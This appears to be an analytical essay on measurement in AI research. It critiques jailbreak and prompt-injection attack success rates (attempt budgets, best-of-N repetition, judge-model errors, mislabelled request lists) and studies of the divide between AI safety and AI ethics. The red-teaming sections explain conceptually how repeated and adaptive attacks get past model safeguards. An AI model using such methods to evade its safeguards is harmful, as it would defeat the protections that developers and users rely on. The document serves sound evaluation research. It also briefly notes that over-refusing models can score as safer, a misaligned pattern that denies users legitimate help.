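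There is not yet a number that tests and proofs can both bound for the larger claim that a general-purpose AI system won't cause a catastrophe. Image researchers could state every permitted change to an image in one line, but nobody has an agreed list of the situations that a general system might face or create. Testers therefore don't know what to sample from, and people writing proofs don't know what their model must include. Until the two groups agree on a specific harm, setting and period, a successful test and a valid proof may not narrow the range for any common number.

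## Attack success rates in security and alignment research

Researchers who test image classifiers can compare results because they agree on what an attacker may change. Language models are harder to test this way because an attacker can type anything, the model can reply with any text, and someone has to decide whether the reply is harmful. Researchers still tend to summarise the outcome as one percentage, the attack success rate (ASR), and compare it across methods and models as if it were a score on RobustBench.

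The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates from red teaming often can't support the conclusions people draw from them. Two rates may measure different quantities, or measure the same quantity badly.

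### The quantity behind the percentage

Chouldechova and colleagues use a drug comparison to introduce the estimand, the quantity that a study is trying to estimate. If more patients survive for two years on a new drug than survive for three years on an old one, that does not show that the new drug is better. The two estimands differ, so no amount of extra data would make the comparison fair.

For an ASR, they define the estimand through a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

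- **A success criterion**, $s$, which equals 1 if a reply to a harmful request really is undesirable and 0 if it isn't.
- **A distribution of goals**, $\mathcal{D}$, which describes the population of harmful requests that the study is about.
- **Conditions**, $\mathcal{C}$, which cover what the attacker knows, may do and may spend.

If $L(P)$ is the model's reply to request $P$, the estimand for an attacker with one attempt per request is

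$$a = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[s(L(P), P) = 1\big].$$

In an actual experiment, a finite list of requests stands in for $\mathcal{D}$, and a "judge", usually another language model, stands in for $s$.

Probabilistic threat models are central to influential work in machine-learning security, such as research on whether an attacker can extract a model's training data. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that these models are largely absent from red teaming of generative AI, despite strong parallels between the two fields. Many jailbreak papers therefore report an attack success rate without defining what it measures.

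A made-up example shows how much this leaves open. A tester tries the same three attack prompts on five harmful requests. All three prompts succeed on the first request, only prompt 1 on the second, prompts 2 and 3 on the third, only prompt 3 on the fourth, and none on the fifth.

| Rule for counting success | ASR |
|---|---|
| All three prompts work on the request | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Prompt 1 works on the request | 2 of 5 (40%) |
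| Share of all attempts that work | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Best single prompt, used on every request | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| At least one prompt works on the request | 4 of 5 (80%) |

Researchers use different rules for counting an attack as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one well-known study counted a request as broken if at least one attempt worked, while another reported the best single prompt, though both called the result "Top-1". *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the strictest rule, in which every attempt must succeed, because it measures how reliably an attack works. Adding attempts can lower the rate under this rule but never raise it, and the reverse is true when one success is enough.

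### One attempt against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 study that compared a new jailbreak method with an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat, a language model from Meta. The new method had an ASR of 0.89 and the established one 0.31. But the new method made 392 attempts at each harmful request and could submit the most promising reply, while the established method got only one reply to each.

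Take a request that produces a harmful reply only 1% of the time. One attempt fails with probability 0.99, and 392 independent attempts all fail with probability $0.99^{392}$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

On requests like this, two equally good methods would score 0.01 and 0.98 if the first had one attempt and the second had 392. The published scores therefore don't show whether the new method is better or worse than the other. An attacker with a script could realistically make 392 attempts.

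Counting only one attempt for the established method also leaves out the 500 steps it spent refining its prompt before anyone scored a reply. Mania and colleagues had complained about similar hidden attempts in RL. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also scoring 392 of the intermediate prompts, so that both methods get the same number of chances. This correction doesn't require training in security. As with the fluid simulations, researchers' freedom to design their own comparisons explains the mistake at least as well as a divide between fields does.

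To measure the effect of the extra attempts, the team reran the new method's experiment on two Llama 2 models. The method varies a model's settings, and the 2023 study had concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable. With one attempt per request, the ASR stayed around 0.2 under nearly all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose sharply under some. Under those settings, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which makes at least one success much more likely over many attempts.

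The team then tested simple repetition as an attack. They sent 160 unaltered requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, and for 83% of the requests at least one reply counted as harmful. That study had reported an ASR of 31% for the same requests with one attempt, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts. Most of the other methods scored below 60% on this model. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but a sophisticated method that can't clearly beat repetition is hard to call an advance. This is some evidence that poor comparisons allow weak methods to persist, at least among attacks on older models.

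### What a hundred attempts add

Attempts at different requests are not equally likely to succeed, so nobody can work out the ASR for many attempts from the ASR for one. For example, prompt-injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. These figures come from a chart in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, which Willison (2025) transcribed in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The security company Gray Swan ran the test, using attacks from a public competition that had already worked on several models.

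If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would be

$$1 - 0.953^{10} \approx 38\%, \qquad 1 - 0.953^{100} \approx 99\%.$$

The second prediction is far too high, possibly because some targets are much harder to break than others. If 37% of targets never break and each attempt on the rest succeeds 7.5% of the time, the predicted rates match all three published figures almost exactly.

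But it isn't the only explanation that fits. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success varies smoothly between requests, following a beta distribution. For large numbers of attempts $N$, the share of requests still unbroken then shrinks as a power of $N$:

$$1 - \mathrm{ASR}(N) \approx c\,N^{-b},$$

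where $c$ and $b$ depend on the attack, the model, the judge and the set of requests. In their tests, 100 attempts per request were enough to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. For Opus 4.5, the share of unbroken targets fell from 66.4% at ten attempts to 37.0% at a hundred. If it fell by the same factor again, 79% of targets would be broken after a thousand.

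| Attempts | Published ASR | If all targets are equally weak | If 37% never give way | If the power law holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | does not apply |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | not published | 100% | 63% | 79% |

A company worried about a persistent attacker needs to know which of the last two columns is more accurate, but the published figures aren't enough to determine this. A company that saw only the first row might think the model was safe enough, but it would overestimate the risk if it scaled up that row by assuming independence.

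Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. After one attempt, the attack success rate was 12.6% against GPT-5.1 and 12.5% against Gemini 3 Pro, but after a hundred it was higher against Gemini 3 Pro, at 92.0% compared with 87.8%. Feng and colleagues found a clearer reversal between two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini, where the method that was weaker on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

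VentureBeat reported the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% as coding results, but they come from Gray Swan's general benchmark for models that use tools. The coding test in Anthropic's system card, the safety report released with Opus 4.5, used an attacker that learned from its failures. Depending on the model's reasoning setting, the attacker succeeded in 0.3% or 0.7% of cases with one attempt and in 10.0% or 17.5% with 200. VentureBeat's table also put the 4.7% beside an 89% for GPT-5 that came from a different test by different testers, although VentureBeat warned in the article that some of its figures did not measure the same thing.

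Comparisons within a single test can be sound. Anthropic ran the same coding attacks on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they succeeded in 70.0% or 87.5% of cases after 200 attempts. The newer model's improvement is too large to depend on measurement details. Developers can therefore make and measure progress under their own fixed test conditions, even though the field still lacks common ones.

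Anthropic's test of computer use, in which the model operates a screen, was probably much smaller. Every rate reported for 200 attempts is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests there were only 14 scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 appeared more vulnerable with added safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%), but that would be a difference of one scenario. Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning scored 0%, and Anthropic described the benchmark as saturated. With 14 scenarios, a score of 0% is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true attack success rate as high as 19%.

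The company said it would develop stronger attacks. According to VentureBeat, attacks then succeeded against the next model, Opus 4.6, in 78.6% of computer-use cases after 200 attempts without safeguards, and in none of the coding cases. The rise from 0% to 78.6% could come from a weaker model, a stronger attacker or both. An adaptive attacker is more realistic than a fixed list of prompts, but if it keeps improving, scores from different years are hard to compare.

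The denominator can also vary. In Anthropic's browser test, Opus 4.5's rate was 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with the latest ones. These are shares of the attacks that the model encountered, because models that take different routes through a website encounter different numbers of attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average of 3.77% for indirect attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and explains that this is the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's own test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use. Neither the 1.4% nor the 3.77% is comparable with Opus 4.5's 63.0%.

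### Requests that broke no rule

Two studies that use the same number of attempts could still measure safety badly if their "harmful" requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 160 requests written for a large comparison of jailbreak methods, ten for each of 16 categories that AI companies' policies restrict. With no jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded, depending on the model, and in some categories the rate was as high as 94%.

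The list helps to explain these rates. One of the requests in the adult-content category was for tips on using adult dating apps, which doesn't seem to violate any reasonable reading of the policies. Chouldechova and colleagues checked all ten requests about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy in one case and clearly not in two. The other seven were borderline, often because the request asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden instead of telling it to. The original study reported an ASR above 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban.

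If a list of harmful requests includes harmless ones, an overly cautious model that refuses to discuss dating apps would get a better safety score than one that helps. The list could still rank models correctly if every model answered the harmless requests equally often. Comparing scores between categories also doesn't establish which category is most dangerous, since one may contain milder requests than another.

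Lists of test requests also go out of date. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that unaltered requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, often succeeded against older models and sometimes against newer ones, possibly because company policies had changed. The paper therefore treated every request on the list as one the model should reject. This is a reasonable way to compare attacks and defences, but the resulting ASR no longer measures how often a model breaks its developer's rules.

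### Errors by automated judges

Human experts are too slow and expensive to read thousands of replies, so most studies leave the decision to a judge model. Let $a$ be the true probability that an attack succeeds. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful replies that it correctly flags, and its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. With one attempt per request, the expected ASR is

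$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

The first term counts real successes that the judge catches and the second counts false alarms.

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Attacks succeed on both systems half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The judge could reach this accuracy by flagging 76% of harmful replies and 16% of harmless ones for system A, and 90% and 30% for system B. The expected ASR would then be 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B. A reader would conclude that B is less safe, but the scores differ only because the judge misses more of A's harmful replies and wrongly flags more of B's harmless ones.

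With known error rates, a researcher can rearrange the formula to recover the true probability:

$$a = \frac{\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

This gives 0.5 for both systems. But to know the judge's error rates, the researcher needs human labels for replies from each system, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely assess judges separately for each model.

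Such errors can reverse published results. In one study they cite, a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attacks instead, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Studies from 2026 differ widely on how accurate the judges are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected replies that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful in attacks on four models. People labelled 6,642 of them and found only 22% harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of the same replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judging methods against existing human labels, using the same language model for the five that needed one. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of 400 replies and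 wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless ones.

One judge, from the HarmBench test suite, appears in both studies. Mu found it 88.3% accurate on the 400 replies, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* found it between 45% and 58% accurate on two models' replies to unaltered requests. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* obtained 82% and 90% in two further comparisons with human labels.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* included only replies that one judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. Its low scores therefore reflect hard cases rather than a typical experiment. Mu's 400 replies included refusals, but they came from older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, and the JADES team had assembled them. JADES also did best on a set that a rival judge's developers had collected, with 330 replies and no refusals.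 This is more convincing evidence of its quality.

The people who labelled replies for *A Coin Flip for Safety* also used a different standard from StrongREJECT's. They counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, whereas StrongREJECT scores replies on how specific and convincing they are. Some of the "errors" may therefore be disagreements about the success criterion, which must be defined before a judge can be called accurate or inaccurate.

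Even a good judge can overstate the ASR when real successes are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and has JADES's false positive rate of 5.8%. If attacks really succeed 2% of the time, the expected measured ASR is about 7.5%, and about three-quarters of the apparent successes are false alarms.

Repeated attempts make this much worse. If a model gives 50 harmless replies to a request and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.942^{50}$, or about 95%. In practice the mistakes are not independent, but an attack that makes thousands of attempts still has many chances to produce a harmless reply that the judge wrongly flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this effect in Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of each request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of all the attacks,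 but the lowest after the team multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful.

That correction is rough because it ignores harmful replies that the judge missed and treats each request as if it had a single flagged reply. If people confirm 22% of flagged replies, a request with five of them has about a 71% chance of at least one real success, assuming the replies are independent. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

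It also offers ReliableBench, a set of 41 requests on which judges are more often right. Keeping only these raised the judges' average accuracy from 57% to 70%. But dropping hard-to-judge requests changes the distribution of goals, and the paper suggests that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence. The resulting ASR may be less useful than a noisier one that covers the harms that matter.

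### Finding a failure and measuring a rate

Many red teamers can fairly reply that their job is to find examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought of, so that developers can fix them, and that they never set out to measure anything. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof". One harmful reply that a person has checked proves that the model can produce it. For that purpose, 392 attempts are better than one, and an unfair comparison with another method does no harm.

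Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also defends measurement, but only for harms that are common enough. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's rate of harmful replies is 1% or 0.5%, and finds none in 520 prompts. That result is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so the test provides little evidence about which is true. At even lower rates, no practical number of prompts would be enough.

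Kaur also calculates that, at the 1% rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful reply. But both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful replies in 520 prompts. A clean result is almost no evidence about whether the model *can* produce a certain harmful reply, whereas one reproduced example is strong evidence that it can.

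She objects to the ASR itself because it gives a tester only half of the information they need. Suppose an attack breaks unsafe models 90% of the time. If it breaks safe models only 10% of the time, a failed attack is nine times as likely against a safe model. If it also breaks safe models 90% of the time, a failed attack doesn't help the tester tell which kind of model they are facing. The attack with the highest ASR may therefore be the best for finding failures but poor for comparing models.

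### Making the rates comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend four changes. Researchers should define what they are measuring, for example with a probabilistic threat model. They should compare only estimands that would support their conclusion if the exact values were known. They should check that complying with each request would meet the success criterion. They should report the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack, and correct the ASR where the rates differ substantially. Chouldechova and colleagues also want any new method that relies on many attempts to beat simple repetition with the same number of attempts.

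The example of the two equally safe systems shows that using identical procedures isn't enough. It isn't always necessary either. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but different prompts, and perhaps different judges, in English and French. RobustBench, by contrast, can use a single procedure because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong.

Feng and colleagues would add the measured or predicted ASR at large numbers of attempts. Mu's results suggest that judges that divide the decision into parts work better than those that give a single overall verdict, though the study covers only six methods and two sets of English replies.

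None of these recommendations requires the whole field to adopt one attempt budget. A shop's chatbot might meet millions of people who each try once, while a company's coding assistant might face one attacker who tries thousands of times. Researchers could publish the outcome of every attempt at every request, along with the judge's verdict and a sample of human labels, so readers could calculate the success rate for the attacker they expect. Few studies keep or release such detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the logged data from earlier work wasn't enough to redo the comparisons.

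## Co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers who report attack success rates agree on what they are trying to measure. AI ethics and AI safety researchers, two larger groups that study the harms of AI, have less in common. AI ethics researchers mostly work on harms that people already experience, such as biased hiring software, surveillance and automated decisions that nobody can appeal. AI safety researchers mostly work on AI systems that might escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe.

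*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how separate the AI safety and AI ethics groups are by looking at who writes papers with whom. It finds that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. The paper connects the split to two long-running complaints. Critics of AI safety say its focus on speculative catastrophes draws money and talent away from present harms, while critics of AI ethics say calls for "justice" are too vague for engineers to act on.

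### How papers and authors got their labels

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning and AI in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or trustworthy systems. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "gender bias" and "facial recognition". In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but their false positive rates were 41% and 56%. They therefore used a language model to check each match and discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442.

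The language model decided which papers to keep, but the keywords decided which field each paper belonged to. A paper's score was

$$s = \frac{\text{safety matches}}{\text{safety matches} + \text{ethics matches}}.$$

A paper counted as safety if its score was 1, ethics if it was 0, and mixed if it was in between. Authors got labels the same way, based on all their papers combined. The author network left out anyone with only one paper.

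| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

By this measure, just over half of the authors in the network had worked on both subjects, which fits poorly with the paper's description of the two fields as "deeply insular".

### What random mixing would give

The share of collaborations that join two members of the same group is called homophily. It has to be compared with what chance would produce. If two groups make up shares $p$ and $q$ of all authors, and everyone picks co-authors at random, the expected homophily is

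$$p^2 + q^2.$$

If two groups made up 90% and 10% of authors, random mixing would put 82% of co-authorships within a group, so a result of 83.1% would show almost no preference for one's own group. Roytburg and Miller's 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors are much closer in number ($p = 0.551$, $q = 0.449$), so random mixing gives 50.5%.

They compared their result with two null models. One shuffled the authors' labels without changing who had worked with whom, which should produce a figure close to 50.5%. The other rewired the collaborations at random but kept each author's number of co-authors. They report that 83.1% was significantly higher than either model would produce, with $p$-values well below 0.01, but they don't state the models' averages. By the simple formula, 49.5% of collaborations should cross between the groups, but 16.9% did, about a third as many.

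However, the 83.1% can't describe only the authors in the first two columns of the table, because a safety-only author and an ethics-only author can't have written a paper together. Every paper in the data contains at least one keyword. On a shared paper, a safety keyword would make the ethics author mixed, and an ethics keyword would make the safety author mixed. The 16.9% must therefore involve authors with mixed records.

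The study's other figures help to show what happened. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. Let $a$ be the share of all collaborations that join two safety authors, $b$ the share that join two ethics authors, and $c$ the share that cross. If there are only two groups,

$$\frac{a}{a+c} = 0.735, \qquad \frac{b}{b+c} = 0.682, \qquad a+b+c = 1.$$

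Solving these gives $a = 0.469$, $b = 0.362$ and $c = 0.169$, so $a + b$ is exactly the published 83.1%. The calculation evidently used two groups, and presumably placed mixed authors on the side they leaned towards, though the paper doesn't describe this step. Safety authors account for 55.3% of the places in these collaborations, so random mixing would give 50.6%, which hardly changes the expected figure. The gap between 50.6% and 83.1% is real, but some of it may come from the way the study labelled its authors.

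### Shared papers produce shared labels

When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both of their labels. This pushes co-authors into the same group even if there are no separate communities.

Imagine that a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Two authors have three papers each, one of which they wrote together, and each author joins whichever group most of their papers belong to. An author's label matches the shared paper unless both of the other two papers went the other way, so it matches three times in four. The two authors end up with the same label with probability

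$$\left(\tfrac34\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac14\right)^2 = 62.5\%,$$

although the subjects were random. Shuffling the authors' labels afterwards wouldn't reveal this, because the shuffle breaks the connection between a shared paper and its authors' labels. Neither would rewiring the collaborations. A better null model would shuffle the labels of the papers and then recalculate those of the authors.

Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking any two that share an author. They labelled each paper from its own words, which avoids the problem. Homophily in this network was 71.2%, against about 52% for random mixing by the same calculation. Links between safety and ethics papers were about 60% as common as expected by chance, compared with a third for collaborations between authors. Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower homophily to a few people who publish in both fields. That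 is plausible, since one person with 20 papers creates 190 links, but the way they labelled authors could also explain some of the difference.

Errors in the keywords could also have hidden part of the split, because random errors make two groups look less separate than they are. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a fairness paper that mentions validating its data can count as mixed.

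The choice of categories matters too. The safety list includes "explainability", "truthfulness" and "AI robustness". *Whose Safety?* (2026) puts research on truthfulness, reliability and explainability in a separate category because both fields claim it. Under that scheme, many of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers would belong to neither field. Specialists in any subject also tend to write with one another, so it's hard to say whether 83.1% is unusual without a comparison with another pair of subjects, such as translation and speech recognition.

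The number of papers grew from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, according to the version Roytburg and Miller presented at a 2026 conference. They describe the schism as growing, but they calculated homophily only for the whole period, so they have no evidence of a trend.

### Distances and connecting authors

Roytburg and Miller next measured how many steps it takes to get from one author to another through a chain of co-authors. The table shows the share of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

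| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

They emphasise that 16.9% is below the 21.5% they would expect if the labels were random. But within five steps, an ethics author is more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author, so ethics researchers seem to be loosely connected to each other as well as to safety researchers. After seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average for within-group pairs was no longer statistically significant.

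They also argue that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the groups, and the top 5% lay on 88.1%. With shuffled labels, the figures were 52.9% and 86.4%, so most of this concentration comes from the structure of the whole network, where people with many co-authors lie on many paths whatever their subject.

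When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1% fell from 58.0% to zero, and they called the connection between the two fields extremely fragile. The share also fell to zero in both null models, probably because the removed authors were the ones being counted. Their figures don't support their claim that connectivity fell far faster than in the null models. After they removed 200 authors, the top 5% still carried 50.8% of the paths in the real network, compared with 47.5% in the null model with shuffled labels and 18.3% in the one with rewired collaborations. This measure also can't show whether anyone lost their route to the other field, because it records only who lies on the remaining paths.

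The changes in homophily are better evidence that a few people account for much of the collaboration between the groups. Homophily rose from 83.1% to 85.8% without the top 100 authors and to 90.7% without the top 400. Even then, about one collaboration in eleven was between the groups.

### From separate authors to separate evidence

Evidence from safety and ethics research can accumulate even if the two groups seldom write papers together. Croce and Hein corrected dozens of published robustness scores by attacking other people's networks, without needing to collaborate with the inventors. Some independence is useful for that kind of checking. By contrast, retrieval researchers shared a field, conferences and test data, yet spent years publishing improvements over weak baselines.

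Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between the fields. They chose co-authorship over citations because they considered citations a noisy sign of influence. They also state that the two fields' empirical standards are "almost entirely disjoint", but they didn't count which benchmarks the papers used. They describe safety researchers as attacking models to find catastrophic failures and ethics researchers as auditing them for bias.

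The closest thing to citation data comes from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They selected papers by source rather than by keyword, collecting 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They then used a language model to classify whether each paper referred to the other field and how seriously it engaged with that field.

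| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer to the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Refer to it without engaging much | 21% | 34% |
| Engage with it or combine the fields' concerns | about 4% | about 5% |

The remaining 163 papers included 59 that tried to connect problems in the two fields and 32 that mainly attacked the other side. Such attacks were more than four times as common among ethics papers as among safety papers. About three in ten of the connecting papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with one in ten of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 dealt with the robustness of AI systems to attacks, which a fifth of the disengaged papers covered.

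These judgements are uncertain. Two people checked 272 papers, and their initial agreement was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the language model's reasons and revised some of their scores, so the final figures aren't fully independent of the model.

The study strengthens the case that the fields pay each other little attention, but mentions of a field don't reliably show whether researchers use its results. A fairness researcher could use an interpretability method from a safety laboratory without mentioning AI safety, or discuss AI safety for a whole page without using any of its findings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that separation can lead one field to rediscover the other's ideas, but they don't count any cases.

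The claim that the divide stops evidence from accumulating is still untested, because neither study collected the necessary data. A direct test would record which benchmarks each paper used and whose results it cited, then compare the overlap between the two fields with what chance would give. It would also check how each paper used the results it cited. If later ethics papers corrected or extended safety results, evidence would be accumulating even if no safety researcher had co-written those papers.

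### What each group counts as evidence

Researchers may read each other's work without accepting it as evidence. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes one part of the safety field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of establishing what is true. Its members draw on effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) and on the study of risks to humanity's survival. The paper examines how this community forms and spreads its ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

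Of the four, only research papers resemble the material in the co-authorship study. A forecast or a forum post can change what safety researchers believe without appearing at a conference, so conference papers may give a poor picture of how this community's evidence accumulates. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths. Ahmed and colleagues did not study the ethics community in depth, so their work can't show how the two communities differ.

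In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) directly compared researchers from different backgrounds. They surveyed 93 people and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. The survey covered technical researchers, sociotechnical researchers (who study AI together with the people and institutions around it), and specialists in governance and moral philosophy.

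The groups agreed on a good deal. One interviewee said of the two fields that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same". The groups gave similar severity ratings to four risks, ranging from the loss of skills to human extinction. Everyone also valued research with people more highly than their own practice suggested.

They differed more on methods. For a serious present-day risk, sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points more useful than methods without them. For technical researchers, the estimated gap was 0.42 points. Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines least often. Some thought interviews might be easier to manipulate than numbers. However, one technical interviewee criticised colleagues for choosing an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100 and then treating it as a measure of goodness.

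Much of what Bo and colleagues call a gap in commensurability, a word that recalls Kuhn, seems to be practical. Respondents rated lack of time and lack of money as the biggest barriers. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under \$1,000, while another lost the grant for a planned study with human participants that would have cost \$300,000. A researcher may run a benchmark because it is affordable, not because they think it is better evidence. The sample probably understates the disagreement, since Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together.

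*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes common standards of evidence, but contrasts safety with mainstream AI research, not ethics. Most AI papers show what a system can do on average, whereas a safety claim has to show what a system won't do even in the worst case, so the 0.1% of tests that failed matter more than the 99.9% that passed. Navaie's code has eight principles, including independent verification and an explicit account of uncertainty, and a three-level scale for scoring papers. The code assesses whether outsiders can check a claim, but doesn't certify systems as safe.

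In a pilot, Navaie scored ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim. With so few papers and only one person scoring them, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. But if independent checks are this rare within alignment research, closer ties with ethics researchers wouldn't be enough to make its results cumulative, because somebody would still have to repeat the experiments.

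### Different questions about the same systems

Some researchers would say that the two fields don't need comparable results because they study different questions. Safety researchers may test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, while ethics researchers may test whether it gives worse advice to people who write in a dialect, and an average of the two results would be useless. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more contact between the fields, but accept that separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry that would be diluted if the fields were forced together. A single shared benchmark might also narrow both fields, as Koch and Peterson believe happened in machine learning.

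Part of this disagreement is about which work counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a simple view of the field conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about it. On this view, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so most work on algorithmic discrimination would count as safety research.

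AI safety and AI ethics researchers often evaluate the same systems, and a safeguard against one harm can worsen another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model's predictions against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that learning is harder when it must be both robust and private than when it must be only one of these.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company makes its chatbot's filter stricter.

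| | Old filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 8% | 2% |
| Harmless messages blocked, standard English | 2% | 3% |
| Harmless messages blocked, regional dialect | 3% | 9% |

A safety team would report that attacks now succeed a quarter as often, and an ethics team would report that the filter now blocks dialect speakers three times as often as other users, up from one and a half times. The company could see the trade-off without converting one result into the other, but only if both teams tested the same versions of the filter.

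Roytburg and Miller propose something close to this, a shared benchmark in which a model would have to resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly in the same test. If the benchmark published the two scores separately, each field could keep its own question and standard of success. If the teams instead tested different versions of the model, each could publish a correct result without anyone noticing that the same change had caused both results.

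## Developers' risk claims and the reviewers who check them

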